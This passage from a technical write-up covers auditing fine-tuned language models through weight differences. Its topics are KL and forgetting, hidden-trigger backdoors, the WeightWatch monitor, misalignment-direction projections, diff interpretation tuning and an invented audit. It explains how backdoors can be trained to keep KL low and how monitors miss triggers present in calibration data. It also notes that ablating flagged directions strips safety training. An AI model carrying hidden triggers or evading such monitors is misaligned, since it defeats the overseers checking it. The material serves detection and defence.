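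| Task | Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 25.0 / 3.0 |
| IFEval | SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 47.8 / 6.2 |
| IFEval | RL | 2.6 / 1.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| MMLU | Self-SFT | 39.3 / 34.6 | 3.0 / 14.0 |
| MMLU | SFT | 48.4 / 28.9 | 9.2 / 11.9 |
| MMLU | RL | 4.1 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Countdown | Self-SFT | 796.7 / 25.3 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Countdown | SFT | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
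| Countdown | RL | 70.6 / −0.6 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

RL had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six comparisons, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting in four of the six. On MMLU, for example, ordinary SFT gave Qwen three times the KL of Self-SFT but slightly less forgetting.

Across all 18 results, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation (0.52²). This isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 from a quadratic fit. The rank correlation is about the same, at 0.54, so the very large Countdown values don't explain why the Pearson correlation isn't higher.

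Part of the problem is that similar KLs can come with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. RL on Countdown gave Llama a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on IFEval gave it a KL of 61.1 and a 26-point drop. Within IFEval, the six results rank the same by KL as by forgetting. KL therefore seems most useful for comparing fine-tunes on the same prompts, and large differences in KL are more informative than small ones. It doesn't replace testing the old abilities that matter.

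Both groups trace RL's advantage to training on answers that the current model has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an RL method that trained only on correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as one that also trained on incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues found that SFT also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

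### Triggers that an average hides

KL measured on one set of prompts can miss a large change on others. For example, if a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in 100,000 and raises the KL on that prompt by 50, the average KL rises by only 0.0005.

A developer can also train a model to pass the test. The fine-tunes in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* each had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that the model brought up only when a prompt began with a secret code. On prompts with a wrong code or none, the training penalised KL divergence from the original model, to keep it low on ordinary prompts.

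The researchers then gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 access to both models and up to 20 messages to find the topic. It did poorly, and on one model even 100 messages barely helped. An agent that knew the code did well with few messages. Comparing outputs therefore works once the auditor has the right input, but is a poor way to find it.

Besides reporting the average KL, it helps to measure KL separately on several kinds of prompt and to read the answers with the highest values. None of these steps will reveal a trigger that is absent from the test set.

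### Monitoring activations along the strongest directions

The update contains the trigger's effect even if the auditor never types the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan use this in WeightWatch, which works as follows:

1. **Subtract.** In every layer, compute the update to the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix, the two that write to the running vector.
2. **Find directions.** Take the 20 strongest output directions of each update, or 40 per layer.
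3. **Calibrate.** Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the running vector and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values.
4. **Monitor.** Flag a new input if any token takes any direction outside its recorded range by more than a small margin, then widen the range to include it.

The idea is that fine-tuning gave the model new directions to write along, and ordinary text may seldom use some of them. In a model given a backdoor through RL, one direction in the update to an early-layer matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction in that update, so checking only the first few would have missed it.

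There is a simple bound on false alarms. If $n-1$ ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary input has a $1/n$ chance of being the highest so far and a $1/n$ chance of being the lowest. For $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that is 4%. The measured rates were lower:

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chat |
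|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, one multi-trigger model | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 45 checkpoints | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| RL, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The ranges for full fine-tuning are averages for three types of trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their results as 93% to 100% detection, but the multi-trigger LoRA is well below that. They suggest that its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the calibration text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a repeat with unusual trigger words still reached only 70% by the end of the answer. Detection was also worse in an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models that often gave incoherent answers. The method caught 56% to 99% of their triggered requests by the end of the answer, depending on the type of trigger.

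The method also recognised questions about subjects that three other models had been trained to forget, with detection rates of 36%, 91% and 95%.

Removing a direction from the running vector tests whether that direction causes the behaviour. In a model trained to block harmful answers, removing flagged directions and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the directions matter, and the same method can also remove safety training.

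WeightWatch needs the starting model and a large sample of ordinary prompts. Using the fine-tuned weights alone worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. WeightWatch can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. If the trigger is already in the calibration text, the recorded range will include it and the monitor may never flag it. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a service with 100,000 requests a day would have 500 false alarms to investigate each day.

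Developers can use the same directions to look for ordinary changes. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruct models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, collected the ten conversations that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what they had in common. Emoji appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions for Qwen and one or two for each of the others. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

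The absence of a direction is weaker evidence. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the top 20 directions had a political description. That data may have changed the model's behaviour very little, or the change may have been spread over weaker directions.

### Projecting the update onto a known direction

An auditor looking for a particular behaviour can check whether the update writes along a direction already linked to that behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found their misalignment direction by taking the difference between the running vector's average over misaligned answers and its average over aligned answers.

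If $p$ is such a direction with length 1 and the matrix has $n$ outputs, a simple measure is

$$e = \frac{\lVert p^{\top}\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F / \sqrt{n}}$$

The denominator is the projection expected for a random update of the same size, so a value of 1 means chance. Drake and Eberstadt report the following multiples of chance for Qwen2.5-32B, pooled over four training seeds:

| Method and starting model | Insecure code | Secure code |
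|---|---|---|
| LoRA, base | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| LoRA, instruct | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full SFT, base | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Full SFT, instruct | 1.43 | 1.45 |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out, and it is also the combination that caused broad misalignment. Full SFT on insecure code, at 1.4 times chance, looks the same as full SFT on secure code. The secure-code figures are all above chance, so harmless fine-tunes are a better baseline here than a random matrix.

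By the formula above, 3.7 times chance in a model 5,120 wide is only 3.7/√5,120, or about 5%, of the update's norm. The direction also came from models misaligned by LoRA fine-tuning on the same insecure code, which may favour the LoRA result.

The measure has no sign, so it can't show whether the update pushes the model towards misalignment or away from it. To find out, Drake and Eberstadt ran the models on fixed prompts and compared the average change in the running vector with the misalignment direction. The cosine was +0.17 for the rank-1 model in the rank ladder and −0.10 for full SFT. Cosines with random directions were close to zero.

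A projection requires the starting model, a direction for the behaviour and some harmless fine-tunes for comparison. It will miss behaviour that uses a different direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions from four kinds of harmful data, after rescaling the running vector so that its ordinary variation was equal in every direction. The directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.27, and the other pairs had cosines of 0.03 to 0.12. Repeated runs on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

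This affects behaviour too. Removing the medical model's own direction from its running vector cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the insecure-code direction didn't get rid of the misalignment. An auditor who had only the insecure-code direction could easily clear a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Diff interpretation tuning, introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. This training requires thousands of example fine-tunes whose contents are already known.

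For the hidden-topic test, the researchers made 4,760 rank-1 fine-tunes of each starting model and gave every fine-tune its own topic and secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. In each training step, they added the adapter to one of the 4,660 fine-tuned models, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct answer more likely.

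A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). On Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 other questions. The adapter reached 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it hadn't learned to recognise only one type of trigger. In a second test, an adapter had to give the headline behind 100 news stories that a model had been fine-tuned on, and it averaged 4.22.

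The failures are at least as important for an auditor:

- **Other kinds of change.** The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics. Both are close to the lowest possible score.
- **Triggers.** The researchers trained another version to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It got none right in 100 tests on each of five models.
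- **Full fine-tuning.** An adapter trained on rank-1 updates worked well on higher-rank LoRAs. On full fine-tunes it still did well with Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B.

The researchers suggest that triggers are harder because the model would have to run its own detection process backwards. Similarly, if a program prints "yes" only for the right password, it is easy to see that it can print "yes" but hard to work out the password.

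The method is currently useful mainly when an auditor already knows what kind of change to expect and has the resources to make many examples of it. The adapter's answer about any other kind of change is probably worthless, even if it is fluent. The adapter may also interfere with the update it describes, because both act on the model at the same time.

### A worked audit of a hypothetical pair

This example and all its numbers are invented. A company wants to use a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The developer describes it as a base model with SFT on contract summaries. The auditor has the fine-tune, the base model and the official instruct version of that base.

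The fine-tune's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the base model's and 0.9996 with the instruct version's. If the updates are perpendicular to the original weights, these cosines correspond to relative changes of 12.7% and 2.8%. The developer's description is therefore probably wrong about the parent, so the auditor subtracts the instruct weights.

**Size, rank and overlap.** The 2.8% change is well above the 0.2% that rounding could produce. The breakdown by matrix shows something that the average hides:

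| Measure | Other matrices | Down matrices, layers 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 2.5% | 9% |
| Stable rank of down-matrix updates (noise: 1,580) | About 300 | 3 |
| Overlap of the 32 strongest directions | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A stable rank of 3 means the update's strongest direction holds a third of its energy, so that direction's strength is 9% × √(1/3), or 5.2%, of the original matrix's norm. The original matrices have a stable rank of 400, so their strongest direction has 1/√400, or 5%, of the norm. In these three layers, the fine-tune has added a direction as strong as any already there. The new direction displaces one of 32, which explains the slightly lower overlap.

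From the weights alone, the verdict is a small update that preserved the old structure, with three matrices that need an explanation.

The forward KL between the two models' outputs is 0.02 per token on 500 ordinary conversations and 0.30 on 200 contracts. Reverse KL gives a similar pattern, and scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly change, as expected after training on contracts. But if none of 500 randomly chosen conversations shows odd behaviour, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that such behaviour affects less than about 0.6% of ordinary conversations (3/500), and a secret trigger would be far rarer than that.

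**Known directions.** The update's projection onto a misalignment direction is 1.5 times what would be expected by chance, which is within the range of 1.4 to 1.6 for three harmless fine-tunes of the same model. There is therefore no sign of that kind of misalignment, though the direction came from only one type of harmful data. The auditor skips diff interpretation tuning because nobody has trained an adapter for this model.

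The auditor calibrates WeightWatch on 50,000 past conversations. The conversations that score highest and lowest along the new direction in layer 11 have nothing obvious in common. The contracts don't stand out along it either, so contract training doesn't explain why the direction is there. The auditor declines to clear the model for general use, but allows a limited trial in which the monitor blocks anything it flags.

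In the third week, the monitor flags a request that asks for private customer records and contains an odd string of characters. The auditor tests the string offline on 50 harmful requests. The fine-tune complies with 48 of them when the string is included and with one when it isn't. The instruct model refuses all 50 either way. When the auditor removes the layer-11 direction from the running vector, the fine-tune complies with only four of the requests that contain the string. The company then rejects the model.

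If nobody had used the string during the trial, the auditor would still have had a model that looked like a contract specialist, with three matrices that contract training didn't explain.
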